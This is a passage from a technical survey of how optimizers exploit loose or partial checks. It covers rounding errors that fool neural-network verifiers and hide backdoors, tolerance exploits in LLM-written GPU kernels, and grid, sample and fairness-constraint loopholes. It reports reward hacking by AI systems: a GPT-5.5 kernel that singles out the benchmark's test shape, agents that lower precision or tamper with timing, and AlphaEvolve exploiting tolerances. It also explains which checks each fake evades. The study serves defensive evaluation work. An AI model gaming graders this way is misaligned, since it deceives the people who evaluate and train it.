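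The final check has zero tolerance but runs in double precision, so it can still miss a violation smaller than the rounding error. Berthold and colleagues acknowledge that passing it does not prove feasibility in exact arithmetic. The difference doesn't matter for most engineering uses, but for a mathematical record, a check with exact fractions removes the remaining doubt and takes little extra work once somebody has found the packing.

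A separate checker also helps when a language model writes the search program. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* uses a checker that shares no code with the evolved solver. It recomputes the sum of the radii and shrinks the circles slightly to remove rounding artifacts. A tolerance would hardly have mattered in some cases, such as 101 circles, where the record rose from 5.163845 to 5.289154, over 2,000 times what a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ would add. Even the simple starting program beat the old record, which suggests that few people had tried hard to improve it. At 26 and 32 circles, where many groups had searched, the system matched the records or came within 10⁻⁶ of them but didn't beat them, so a loose checker could easily have made these results look like new records.

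### Guarantees that rounding breaks

Rounding can also invalidate a guarantee about a neural network. A robustness verifier tries to prove that no small change to an image's pixels will make the network classify it differently. In theory, a complete verifier given enough time always finds such a change or proves that none exists. Some complete verifiers turn the network into a problem for a mixed-integer solver. Many networks consist largely of units that output max(0, z), and the verifier uses switch variables and big-M constraints to represent whether each unit's z is positive.

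If the solver's tolerance lets one of these switches leak, the solver is likely to report a harmful change to an image that the real network would still classify correctly. Running the network on the changed image exposes this false alarm. A false guarantee is more dangerous because there is no image to test. It can arise because the verifier assumes exact arithmetic, while the real network rounds at every step, often to single precision (about seven significant digits). Suppose that, in exact arithmetic, the correct class beats every other class by at least 0.0000001 for all permitted changes to an image. If rounding shifts the scores by 0.000001, the real network may still misclassify some of the changed images.

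Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched for such failures deliberately. They adjusted images until a complete verifier could only just certify them, then found permitted changes that made the real network give a different answer. They also built networks for which an incomplete verifier, which is faster but may leave some questions undecided, gave false guarantees. Very few ordinary images lie so close to the limit of what a verifier can certify, so random testing would rarely reveal the problem.

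An attacker who can design the network has much more freedom. When numbers of very different sizes are added, the result depends on the order of addition. In double precision, (10¹⁶ + 0.9) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, because neighboring numbers of that size are 2 apart, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 0.9 gives 0.9. Such a sum can serve as a hidden switch that takes one value when the network runs and another in the verifier's calculations. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) used rounding errors to hide a backdoor, a feature that lets an attacker change the network's answers at will, and the verifier missed it completely. Very small changes to the network's weights defeated this attack, but Zombori and colleagues expected that others were possible.

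Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, show that a neural network can violate a verifier's guarantee even when the verifier accounts for its own rounding errors. Such a verifier computes limits that are certain to contain the network's exact output, but the network in use produces a rounded output, which can fall outside those limits and can depend on the order in which a particular chip adds numbers. They built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their behavior accordingly, and every verifier they tested was vulnerable. Unlike a packing, which is the same on every computer and can be checked with exact fractions, a network can behave differently on different computers, so a guarantee has to cover every order of operations that the hardware might use. Szász and colleagues argue that this requires far more computation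 than current verifiers perform.

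## Tolerance in the grading of machine-written GPU code

A GPU kernel is a small program that carries out one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, across thousands of parallel threads on a graphics processor. Nearly all the computation in a modern AI system runs in kernels, so developers want faster ones and increasingly have language models write them. *KernelBench* (2025) introduced the standard test of this skill. Each of its 250 tasks gives a model an operation, a chain of operations or a whole network written in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. The model must write kernels that produce the same outputs in less time.

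The grader runs PyTorch's version and the new kernel on the same random inputs, typically five sets of them. Adding numbers in a different order changes the rounding, so even a correct kernel rarely matches exactly. Graders therefore use a PyTorch function called allclose, which accepts an output if every entry satisfies

|output − reference| ≤ atol + rtol × |reference|

Here atol is the absolute tolerance and rtol is the relative tolerance. KernelBench sets both to 0.0001 for 32-bit numbers and 0.01 for 16-bit numbers. At 0.01, an entry whose correct value is 100 may be off by 1.01, or about 1 percent. An entry whose correct value is 0.001 may be off by 0.01001, about ten times that value. In *KernelAudit*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) examined six graders, four of which use 0.01 for every number format.

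Kernels that pass compete on speed. To train GPT-5 to write kernels, Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, gave a reward of 0 to any kernel that failed and

1/(1 + e^(0.8 − s))

to any that passed, where s is its speed relative to code from PyTorch's compiler. Matching the compiler earns 0.55 and doubling its speed earns 0.77. A kernel passed if every entry was within 0.001 of the reference. One that skipped the work but stayed within this limit could earn almost 1, so they removed problems that a constant output would solve and analyzed the code to reject several kinds of fake kernel.

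### When zeros pass

Softmax turns a row of numbers into positive numbers that sum to 1 by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. KernelBench's softmax problem has rows of 393,216 entries, so the average correct entry is about 0.0000025. Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026), in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, point out that an output of all zeros passes the benchmark's correctness test. At 16-bit precision, the tolerance is 0.01, about 4,000 times the size of a typical entry, and zeros would pass even if the tolerance were 0.0001.

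In circle packing, a tolerance of 0.000001 could add at most 0.0000156 to the score. GPU code is scored on speed, and producing an output within the tolerance may take almost no computation, so exploiting the tolerance could raise the score much more.

Two incorrect softmax kernels passed in Agarwal and colleagues' experiments. One applied softmax separately to chunks of 1,024 entries. Each of the 384 chunks in a row summed to 1, so the row summed to 384 instead of 1. Its entries were 384 times too large, but they were only about 0.001, so the errors were well within the tolerance. The grader scored the kernel at 1.74 times the baseline speed, and Agarwal and colleagues considered it their best result for two days.

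The other kernel scored 283 times the baseline speed but wrote only 0.3 percent of its output. Its rows summed to 0.0026, as they would if the first 1,024 columns were correct and the rest were zero. They investigated only because the speed was physically impossible. Reading 1.6 billion 16-bit numbers and writing as many moves 6.4 gigabytes, which takes about 4 milliseconds on their GPU. A real speedup of 283 would therefore need a baseline of more than a second. Stanford Scaling Intelligence's *KernelBench v0.1* gives a target of 1 to 15 milliseconds for problems of this kind on a newer GPU.

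An output of all zeros passes on 4 of the 60 problems that Agarwal and colleagues checked at 16-bit precision, and on 2 of them at 32-bit. The flaw was partly known. The evaluation group METR dropped 43 tasks when it reused the benchmark for *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025), some of them because their outputs were no larger than about 0.01. The benchmark's developers then repaired many tasks. They also enlarged many problems to make the timing more reliable, but longer softmax rows have smaller entries. The startup Wafer found a similar failure at a tolerance of 0.001. A kernel that used uninitialized memory passed despite returning garbage for a softmax over 16,384 classes, where correct values are about 0.00006.

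### Exploit or undetected error?

Agarwal and colleagues call their two cases exploits, although they had not trained any model against the grader. The chunked kernel looks like an ordinary bug, so "undetected error" is a better description. Kernels often process long rows in blocks, and this one lacks the step that combines the blocks' totals. Its place at the top of the results was less accidental, because leaving out a step saves time and ranking passing kernels by speed selects for such errors.

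*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a kernel that is harder to explain as a mistake. The ReLU operation replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves the rest unchanged. The benchmark's test inputs were all between 0 and 1, so the correct output was the input itself. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that returned the input unchanged if it had the benchmark's exact dimensions, 4,096 by 393,216, and ran a real ReLU kernel for any other size. On the benchmark, it ran at 374 times the baseline speed. This is an exploit because the code singles out the test. It didn't rely on the numerical tolerance, since the output was exactly right for the test inputs.

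In other cases, it is unclear whether a kernel is a hack or an honest mistake. One problem combines a table of 32,768 by 32,768 random predictions with a list of targets, each 1 or −1, and averages a loss over all of the roughly one billion entries. A kernel by the model Kimi K2.6 matched the targets to rows instead of columns, which makes about half of the terms wrong. But its average typically differs from the correct one by only about 0.00001, well within the tolerance of about 0.002. Zhang and colleagues had two language models judge this kernel, and both labeled it a hack. But the available labels were "legitimate", three kinds of hack and "uncertain", with none for an honest mistake.

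To avoid guessing at intent, Li and colleagues classify a wrong output as overfitting to the grader only if a test identifies the mechanism and matches it to a known weakness of that grader. Otherwise they call the output a silent defect. Both kinds earn the same reward in reinforcement learning, so training would make both more common.

### Computing with fewer digits

Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, present a benchmark from the chipmaker NVIDIA with 235 problems taken from 124 AI models. They ran AI agents on it and rejected 589 of the agents' submissions, or 14.5 percent, for reward hacking. The most common type, with 259 kernels or 6.4 percent of all submissions, was the precision downgrade, in which a kernel does a 32-bit problem in 16-bit arithmetic and converts the result back to 32 bits. (Other submissions replaced the timing functions, hid work from the timer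 or replayed stored results, which is tampering with the measurement and doesn't depend on the tolerance.)

The downgrade speeds up the kernel because 16-bit numbers take half as long to move through memory and the GPU can multiply them much faster. Rounding a number to fp16, a common 16-bit format, usually changes it by at most 0.05 percent, well within a 1 percent tolerance. But the error can grow much larger in a long sum. Above 2,048, fp16 can represent only even whole numbers, so 2,048 + 1 rounds back to 2,048, and a running total of 10,000 ones stops growing there. A kernel can avoid this by reading 16-bit inputs but keeping its total in 32 bits. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Shah and Shrestha, 2026) includes a test for this.

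Lin and colleagues responded with tighter tolerances. For ordinary 16-bit and 32-bit problems, they ran the reference repeatedly on random inputs, measured the absolute tolerance it needed, and multiplied that by 1.25. If the reference needs 0.0008, for example, the check allows 0.001. They also reject all-zero outputs when the correct answer is different. That rule alone would not reject the softmax kernel that wrote 0.3 percent of its output, so the tighter tolerance is needed to detect it.

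One objection to calling this an exploit is that engineers lower precision deliberately, because many neural networks work just as well with fewer digits. Lin and colleagues accept this, and permit lower precision if the input and output formats match and the result meets a tight tolerance. Whether the technique counts as an optimization or a hack therefore depends on the limits they chose, and the 6.4 percent figure partly reflects that choice.

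Zhang and colleagues also let the baseline use lower precision. Recent NVIDIA GPUs have a mode called TF32, which shortens 32-bit numbers before multiplying them, and a PyTorch user can turn it on with one line of code. A kernel that uses TF32 looks fast next to a baseline that doesn't. On chains of operations, turning it on in the baseline cut GPT-5.5's average speedup from 1.67 to 0.88, so its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average. When a problem doesn't specify the precision, this is fairer than banning TF32. If a problem needs 32-bit arithmetic, its description should say so, and the baseline should follow the same rule.

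### How tight can a tolerance be?

A tolerance that is too tight rejects correct kernels. Zhang and colleagues raised KernelBench's 32-bit tolerance from 0.0001 to 0.001 because, by their estimate, adding a million numbers in a different order can cause errors of about 0.0001, and a series of such steps can reach 0.0006. At the stricter setting, GPT-5.5 solved 83 percent of the single-operation problems instead of 99 percent, yet its average speedup rose from 0.90 to 1.25. The average rose because the strict check excluded many slow kernels with large sums, though the kernels themselves were no faster.

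*Beyond atol and rtol* (Shi, 2026) explains why no fixed tolerance suits all inputs. The rounding error of a sum depends on the size of its terms, but the sum can be close to zero if the terms cancel. For one normalization kernel, correct versions needed a tolerance of 0.00625 on ordinary random inputs and 0.125 on rows of nearly zero values. A check loose enough for the nearly zero rows will miss many faults on ordinary inputs.

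Human developers usually settle this conflict by loosening the test. From the histories of 11 open-source kernel libraries, Shi estimates that developers loosened tolerances about 2.5 times as often as they tightened them, and one current test has an absolute tolerance of 10,000. Developers have more incentive to loosen a tolerance than to tighten it, because a tight one causes test failures that someone has to deal with, while a loose one draws no complaints until a fault turns up elsewhere.

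Fitting the tolerance to each operation and number format helps somewhat. *Operator-Aware Mixed-Precision Tolerance Calibration for Tensor Kernels* (2026) sets tolerances from errors measured in correct kernels. In Shah and Shrestha's summary of the results, detection of faulty outputs rose from 73.2 to 82.4 percent, while false alarms rose from 0 to 20 in 1,882 tests of correct kernels. Shi's method calculates an error limit for each output entry from the inputs and a description of where the kernel may round. It caught 116 of 124 deliberately faulty kernels, compared with 59 to 83 for four fixed tolerances, and raised no false alarms in almost 34,000 runs of correct kernels on each of two GPUs. However, it requires someone to write an annotated reference program for each operation.

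### Checks that ignore scale, and tests with other inputs

Agarwal and colleagues' main repair is to measure errors relative to the size of the whole output. Their check requires

‖output − reference‖ / ‖reference‖ < 0.02

where ‖y‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of y. An output of zeros has a relative error of exactly 1, however small the correct values are, and the chunked softmax has an error of about 383. A second condition limits the largest single error to 5 percent of the largest correct entry, because one bad entry among a billion hardly affects the overall ratio. Small entries can still go wrong when a few large ones dominate. If a softmax row has one entry of 0.99 and 10,000 entries of 0.000001, a kernel can replace all the small ones with zeros and meet both conditions.

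They also test invariants, properties that every correct output must have, such as softmax rows that sum to 1. A third check compares the share of nonzero entries in the output with the share in the reference. They write that each of these checks alone detects both of their bad kernels. That seems doubtful for the third, because the chunked kernel apparently fills its whole output. An invariant can also miss a bad kernel. A kernel that writes 1/393,216 everywhere produces rows that sum to 1 without reading the input, though its relative error on the benchmark's inputs is about 28 percent.

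The ReLU shortcut passes all of these checks because its output on the benchmark's inputs is correct. Zhang and colleagues catch it by testing each kernel on the original inputs and on the same inputs multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. The shortcut fails on the negative inputs. But these four tests still use allclose, and softmax entries stay below 0.00001 in all of them, so a softmax kernel that returns only zeros would still pass. The table shows the results of applying each repair to the faulty kernels at 16-bit precision.

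| Faulty kernel | Relative error | Row sums | Share of output written | Four input sets with allclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, all zeros | Caught | Caught | Caught | Missed |
| Softmax in chunks | Caught | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Softmax, 0.3 percent written | Caught | Caught | Caught | Missed |
| Softmax, 1/393,216 everywhere | Caught | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| ReLU that returns its input | Missed | Not applicable | Missed | Caught |

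Using the four input sets with the relative-error check would catch all five. Later steps in a long kernel can also shrink errors before they reach the output. To catch these errors, *MKEvolve* (2026) splits the kernel into parts and checks each one.

Researchers disagree about whether to vary the shapes of the inputs as well. In *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, Sarkar (2026) planted typical mistakes in nine kernels, all of which passed a check at one fixed shape. Testing at random shapes against a 64-bit reference caught all nine and passed all 15 correct kernels. One faulty softmax fills incomplete blocks with zeros instead of minus infinity. The exponential of 0 is 1, so every filler entry adds 1 to the total. For a row of three zeros in a block of four, the kernel gives 1/4 for each entry instead of 1/3. The fault doesn't affect rows that fill their blocks exactly,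 and the kernel failed 0 of 10 tests at regular shapes but 6 of 10 at boundary shapes.

Some of the other planted mistakes are less convincing as evidence about KernelBench. One kernel omits a factor of one half from GELU, a common operation in neural networks, which doubles every output. Sarkar blames a loose tolerance for letting it through, but an output of 1.68 where the correct value is 0.84 would fail even with a tolerance of 0.01.

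Zhang and colleagues deliberately keep the shapes fixed. A kernel written for exactly 64 channels can be much faster than a general one, and they regard such specialization as normal engineering. Varying the shape also wouldn't expose the ReLU shortcut, which behaves correctly at every other size. The right policy depends on the stated requirement. A replacement for a general library function has to work at every shape the original accepts, but a kernel for one network can support only the shapes that network uses if it rejects others instead of returning wrong answers.

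Estimates of how many accepted kernels are faulty vary just as much with the requirement. Shah and Shrestha found that 39.5 percent of 2,638 kernels accepted by another system's grader failed checks that involve no tolerance. Most of these kernels turned an infinity or an invalid value in the input into an ordinary number, a case they may not have been meant to handle. Without that check, the figure is 8.7 percent. Li and colleagues found wrong outputs in 4 to 10 percent of the accepted kernels in their two largest collections, depending on the grader, while 52 to 68 percent broke the study's strict rules by leaving the main computation to existing library code. Tightening the tolerance cannot detect this violation when the kernel's output is identical to the reference.

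## Constraints checked at points, on samples or on average

The ReLU shortcut passed KernelBench because the test inputs included no negative numbers. A check that tries only some of the cases a rule covers, or averages over them, accepts all valid solutions but also some invalid ones, so it is a relaxation in the strict sense.

### Zero at every grid point

Suppose a function f must never be negative, and a program tests it at points spaced h apart. The function

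f(x) = −sin²(πx/h)

is 0 at every multiple of h and −1 halfway between them, so it passes even with a tolerance of zero. A finer grid catches this particular function, but the same formula with the new spacing passes again.

The repair requires a limit on how fast f can change. If f changes by at most L per unit of x, then because every x lies within h/2 of some grid point p,

f(x) ≥ f(p) − Lh/2

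If f has Lipschitz constant L and the grid spacing is h, requiring f(p) ≥ Lh/2 at every grid point p guarantees that f is nonnegative everywhere. With L = 10 and h = 0.001, the required margin is 0.005. But the check also rejects valid functions that touch zero, such as x².

L has to bound the slope of every function the optimizer can submit. If the designer estimates it from typical candidates, the optimizer can find a steeper function. The function 0.005 − sin²(1000πx) has the required value of 0.005 at every grid point but drops to −0.995 between them, because its slope reaches about 3,100.

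The number of points also grows quickly with the number of variables. Keeping the margin at 0.005 with L = 10 requires every location to be within 0.0005 of a test point. That takes 1,000 points on a line of length 1 and about 5 billion on a grid in a cube of side 1.

For some families of functions, a theorem limits how far the true maximum can exceed the largest sampled value. Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to search for polynomials with coefficients of 1 and −1 whose absolute value stays small all around the unit circle in the complex plane. They scored each polynomial on a mesh of points, then checked the finished ones on finer meshes. Bernstein's inequality limits the rate at which a polynomial of degree n changes along the circle to n times its maximum absolute value there. With 10,000 evenly spaced points and degree 100, the true maximum can therefore exceed the largest sampled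 value by at most 3.2 percent.

Occasionally a finite check covers every case. Another of their problems, on counting primes, involves sums that must stay below a limit for every x from 1 upward. Chebyshev's classical example is

⌊x⌋ − ⌊x/2⌋ − ⌊x/3⌋ − ⌊x/5⌋ + ⌊x/30⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. This sum changes only at whole numbers and repeats every 30, so 30 tests prove that it never exceeds 1.

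### Around the corner between two checks

The loopholes that AlphaEvolve exploited in practice included positivity conditions that a program had checked only at discrete points. Terence Tao's blog post *math discovery at scale* (2025), by one of the paper's authors, describes the remedy as a scoring function that assumes the worst about whatever it has not measured. With such a function, the researchers could even let AlphaEvolve choose its own grid. If the score subtracts Lh/2, for instance, a spacing of 0.1 instead of 0.001 costs 0.5 points instead of 0.005 when L is 10, so a coarse grid brings no advantage. (Tao also confirms that AlphaEvolve did exploit the tolerance in an early version of the equidistant-points problem, by placing points almost on top of one another.)

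The same difficulty arises when a constraint must hold over time. The moving sofa problem is to find the largest flat shape that can get around a right-angled corner in a corridor of width 1. Gerver found a shape with an area of about 2.2195, and Baek recently proved that no larger one exists. AlphaEvolve proposes a path as a sequence of shifts and turns. The scorer starts with a shape that fills the corridor and removes every part that leaves the corridor along the path.

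If the scorer checked only the first and last positions, a plank 1 wide and 10 long would pass. It fits in the first arm of the corridor and, after a quarter turn, in the second. Its area of 10 is more than four times the true maximum, and a longer plank would score better. Checking more positions along the path reduces the error, but the shape can still cut through the wall between two checked positions.

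The argument for grids works here too. If one step shifts the shape by t and turns it by an angle a (in radians), a point at distance r from the pivot travels at most t + ra, so it is always within (t + ra)/2 of one of its two checked positions. With t and a both 0.001 and r = 2, any point that is at least 0.0015 inside the corridor in both positions stays inside for the whole step.

For a three-dimensional version of the moving sofa problem with two turns, Georgiev and colleagues divided the sofa into small cells and its path into very small steps. They counted only the cells that they could prove stayed entirely inside the corridor throughout the move. By this count, AlphaEvolve's design had a volume of at least 1.81, compared with an estimate of about 1.84. Even the lower figure exceeded the estimated volumes of two earlier designs, 1.7391 and 1.7699. In the original two-dimensional problem,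 AlphaEvolve came within 0.02 percent of Gerver's sofa.

### Energy from a time step

Physics simulators also work in steps, and optimizers have exploited the gaps between steps for decades. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, collected 32 surprising results from researchers who work with evolutionary algorithms. In one, from 1994, Karl Sims bred virtual creatures made of connected blocks. Some of the swimming creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, which drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

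The simulator used Euler's method, which treats speed and force as constant during each step. For a part that swings back and forth on a spring, each step of length h multiplies the energy by

1 + ω²h²

where ω is the frequency of the swing in radians per second. In reality the energy would stay constant. With steps of 0.01 seconds, a slow swing with ω = 1 gains 1 percent in a second, which nobody would notice. At ω = 20, or about three swings per second, the energy grows 50-fold in the same time. A simulator can thus be accurate for the motions its author had in mind and badly wrong for the ones a search prefers.

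In a later project by Cheney and others, evolution could change the length of the simulator's time step, because the simulator saved computation by taking longer steps for soft robots with fewer cells. Evolution produced robots with only a few cells, and their lowest cells sank into the ground between steps, before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator corrected this with an upward force, which gave the robots energy to vibrate across the floor.

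For example, suppose the ground acts as a spring with a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per meter, as in the softened contact models used for planning. A foot moving down at 2 meters per second can sink 2 centimeters in a step of 0.01 seconds without doing any work against the spring. The spring then releases 0.2 joules, enough to lift a 100-gram robot by 20 centimeters. With a step one-tenth as long, the robot would rise only 2 millimeters. The researchers increased the damping on contact, set a minimum size for the robots and changed the rule for the time step. Letting the optimizer influence the step length was harmful here because the score did not penalize the added error, whereas Tao's conservative scoring function did.

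### Equations that hold only at the sampled points

Neural networks can solve differential equations, which relate a function to its rates of change. One approach, the Ritz method, trains a network to minimize an energy that is lowest for the true solution. The energy is an integral, so the program estimates it by quadrature, a weighted sum of values at selected points.

Rivera, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *On quadrature rules for solving Partial Differential Equations using Neural Networks*, show how this goes wrong. One of their test problems can be read as an idealized string 10 units long, with its left end fixed at height 0, a weight of 2 per unit of length, and an upward pull of 20 on its right end. If u(x) is the height, the energy is

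½∫u′(x)² dx + 2∫u(x) dx − 20u(10)

The three terms stand for stretching, weight and pull. The true solution is u = x², with an energy of about −666.67.

The program divided the string into ten equal pieces with three quadrature points in each, so there are no points between 2.887 and 3.113. Raising everything to the right of x = 3 by one unit, with the whole climb inside that gap, increases the weight term by 14 and reduces the pull term by 20. The stretching term should rise by more than 6, but the estimate leaves out the climb because no quadrature points lie on it, so the measured energy falls by 6. A climb of 100 units lowers the measured energy by 600, and higher climbs lower it without limit.

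In the experiment, a network with just 10 neurons was able to exploit a gap in the first piece. Its slope there was almost zero at the quadrature points, but its values were far from the true ones. The measured energy fell below that of the exact solution, which is impossible when the energy is computed correctly.

Measuring the energy at other points reveals the problem. In a run with 50 training points, the estimate from a separate set of 49 began to diverge after about 1,000 passes. Rivera and colleagues also built a version of the Lh/2 margin into training by calculating an upper limit on the quadrature error from the network's weights and adding it to the energy. With 50 points, the final energy estimate was −666.07, very close to the true value. With 20 points it was −622, because the added term was so large that it pulled the solution away from the right one.

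Another remedy is to compare each piece's estimate with one from a finer division and add points where the two disagree. In their tests, this automatically refined the first piece, where the trouble was. A program can also draw new random points at every training step, so that no gap stays in one place. They recommend this for problems with more than three or four dimensions. With fewer dimensions it is inefficient, because making the estimate ten times as accurate takes a hundred times as many points. *Stochastic Quadrature Rules for Solving PDEs using Neural Networks* (2025) reduces this inefficiency in low-dimensional problems by drawing a new, more accurate quadrature rule each time instead of independent random points.

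### Training against one attack

A typical robustness constraint for small color photographs requires a classifier to stay correct when every color value changes by up to 8/255 of its range, about 3 percent. Each image has 3,072 such values, so checking a grid of possible changes is infeasible. Adversarial training instead uses an attack to look for a change to each image that causes an error, then trains the network on the changed image.

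The fast gradient sign method takes the least computation of the common attacks. It calculates which direction of change in each input value increases the network's error, then moves every value the full allowed amount in that direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses many smaller steps and usually restarts from several random points, so it takes far more computation.

*Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) compared several versions of one-step training. In the table, the strong attack is PGD with 50 steps and 10 random restarts. The second column follows from each version's rules, ignoring pixel values already close to black or white.

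| Training attack | Changes that stop short of the limit | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under the strong attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start at the image, step 8/255 | 0% | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Random start, step 8/255 | 50% | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random start, step 10/255 | 37.5% | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random start, step 16/255 | 0% | 86.05% | 0.00% |

The two versions that failed completely always moved each value to the limit, so the network never trained on anything in between. For example, the error might be 1 + sin(πd), where d is the change to a single value, scaled so that the limit is 1. The error rises from d = 0, so the attack jumps to d = 1. The error there is 1, the same as for the unaltered image, while at d = 0.5 it is 2. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) explains that the network learns to make the slope useless as a guide to harmful changes.

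Wong and colleagues named this sudden failure catastrophic overfitting. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes a run in which accuracy under the strong attack collapsed around the 13th pass through the data, while accuracy under the one-step attack jumped. The jump occurred on test images as well as training images, so detecting the problem required a different attack rather than new images. Measuring PGD accuracy on a small batch during training and stopping at the collapse raised the first version in the table to 38.86 percent.

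PGD is only a search, so it can miss harmful changes. For small networks that read handwritten digits, Wong and colleagues also computed the exact answer with a mixed-integer solver. A network from one-step training was right on 97.53 percent of images under PGD and provably right on 96.8 percent, so the network was robust and the PGD figure was less than one percentage point too high.

The explanation based on untested changes is probably incomplete. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) lists later fixes and finds that none adequately explains the mechanism. One of these fixes removes the limit on the training changes and makes them larger. *SORA* (2026) still includes plain one-step training as a baseline because it is known to fail in this way.

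### Fair to each group, unfair where they overlap

Checks on groups can also miss differences between subgroups. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which race and gender divide a population into four equal parts. The classifier approves all black men and all white women, and nobody else.

| | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
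| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Approval rates are equal when checked by race alone or gender alone, but they are as unequal as they can be across the four combinations of race and gender.

Kearns and colleagues found similar, less extreme violations after applying standard machine-learning methods to real data. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a review, reports that common fairness algorithms frequently meet the constraint for single attributes while substantially violating it for combinations. Such a classifier can arise without anyone designing it. If equalizing the listed groups reduces accuracy, training tends to equalize them in the way that loses the least accuracy, which may shift the errors onto unlisted combinations.

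Listing every combination of attributes soon becomes impractical, since 18 yes-or-no attributes have 262,144 combinations. A rule also can't protect every conceivable group, because any imperfect classifier is unfair to the set of people it gets wrong. Kearns and colleagues therefore protect all groups that a simple type of formula can define from the protected attributes. They multiply each group's gap from the overall rate by the group's share of the population, and limit the product. For black women in the example, the product is 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. This weighting makes it possible to check the rule on limited data, but it leaves slack for small groups. A limit of 0.01 would permit a gap of 50 percentage points for a group that makes up 2 percent of the population.

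Finding the worst-treated group amounts to finding a formula that predicts the classifier's decisions from the protected attributes. Kearns and colleagues prove that this is as hard as a well-known learning problem for which no efficient method works in every case, but ordinary learning methods often do well at it in practice. Their algorithm alternates between an auditor, which searches for the group with the largest violation, and a learner, which adjusts the classifier to reduce the violations found so far. Like the proxy-Lagrangian method, it produces a random mixture of classifiers. It approximately equalized false positive rates across all the groups its formulas could define on a dataset about crime in American communities with 18 protected attributes, while keeping error low enough for the classifier to be useful. The guarantee depends on the auditor, since any group it fails to find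 remains unprotected.

### A budget of 10

In reinforcement learning, a limit of 10 on expected cost allows a policy whose cost is 10 in every episode. It also allows one whose cost is 0 in 90 percent of episodes and 100 in the other 10 percent. Lagrangian training doesn't distinguish between these policies, because it sets the multiplier using the average cost.

A chance constraint limits the share of episodes whose cost may exceed 10, for example to 5 percent. A tail-risk constraint limits the conditional value at risk, which is the average cost of the worst episodes, such as the worst 5 percent. Each of the following four policies has an average cost of exactly 10.

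| Cost per episode | Episodes over 10 | Average of worst 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Always 10 | 0% | 10 |
| 5 or 15, equally often | 50% | 15 |
| 0 in 90%, 100 in 10% | 10% | 100 |
| 0 in 99%, 1,000 in 1% | 1% | 200 |

The first and last policies satisfy a chance limit of 5 percent, and the first two satisfy a tail-risk limit of 20. If violations earn reward, an optimizer under the chance constraint will tend to concentrate them in as few episodes as possible, because once an episode has gone over 10, further violations in it don't count against the limit. Capped penalties have the same weakness. The tail-risk constraint also counts the size of the violations, but it needs more data. A sample of 1,000 episodes has only 50 in its worst 5 percent, and there is about a 90 percent chance that it contains no example of an accident that happens once in 10,000 episodes.

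A per-state constraint limits the expected future cost from every state the policy can reach. Suppose the policy with costs of 0 and 100 is safe in clear weather and reckless in fog, and one episode in ten is foggy. The expected cost from a foggy start is 100, so a per-state limit of 10 rejects the policy. But if the cost of 100 instead comes from a single risky move with a 10 percent chance of failure, the expected cost just before the move is 10, and the policy passes. The constraint prevents safe states from offsetting dangerous ones, but it still averages over the chance outcomes that can follow each state. To ensure that a cost never exceeds a limit, the constraint has to apply to every outcome that can occur.

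### Fixed and fresh tests

If a solution violates a constraint on 1 percent of inputs, 100 independent random tests all miss the violation with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 percent. If the 100 tests are fixed and the violation lies between them, they miss it every time. An optimizer that scores every candidate on those same tests therefore treats any candidate whose violations all lie between them as feasible.

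The advantage of fresh tests grows with the number of rounds. Suppose 1,000 candidates each fail on a different 1 percent of inputs. About 366 pass a first round of 100 random tests, and about 7 pass five rounds with new tests each time. If the tests are fixed, every candidate that passes the first round also passes the rest. Even fresh tests often miss rare violations. One that affects 0.1 percent of inputs goes undetected in 100 tests 90 percent of the time, however severe it is.

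New tests help only if they are drawn from the whole range that the requirement covers. A problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can cover a 2025 × 2025 grid while leaving exactly one square in every row and column uncovered. Georgiev and colleagues told AlphaEvolve to write a program for grids of any size n but scored it only when n was a perfect square. The program they show finds an optimal tiling for every perfect square but gives inconsistent results for other sizes. New tests on perfect squares would not have changed that. The original problem was unaffected because 2025 is 45². *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) points out that mathematicians must still take the step from AlphaEvolve's finite test set to a general statement.

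Some candidates can also detect a test. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which Charles Ofria wanted to stop self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. The system tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates held steady for a while and then rose, because the test environment always supplied the same inputs and the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received them. Ofria then drew the inputs at random from the same distribution as in the main environment. Copying rates kept rising, though more slowly. Certain tasks sped up copying, and the programs began to perform them only some of the time. A program that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test.

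Repeating the test ten times would have cut that chance to about one in a thousand, though a program that sped up more rarely could still have passed. Ofria's eventual fix was to track copying rates in the main environment and delete any program that copied itself faster there than its ancestors had.

Fresh random tests make scores noisy, so a search that uses them should retest its leading candidates. It can also permanently keep every input that has exposed a violation and test later candidates on those inputs as well as on new random ones.

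## Drift limits and learned reward models in language-model training

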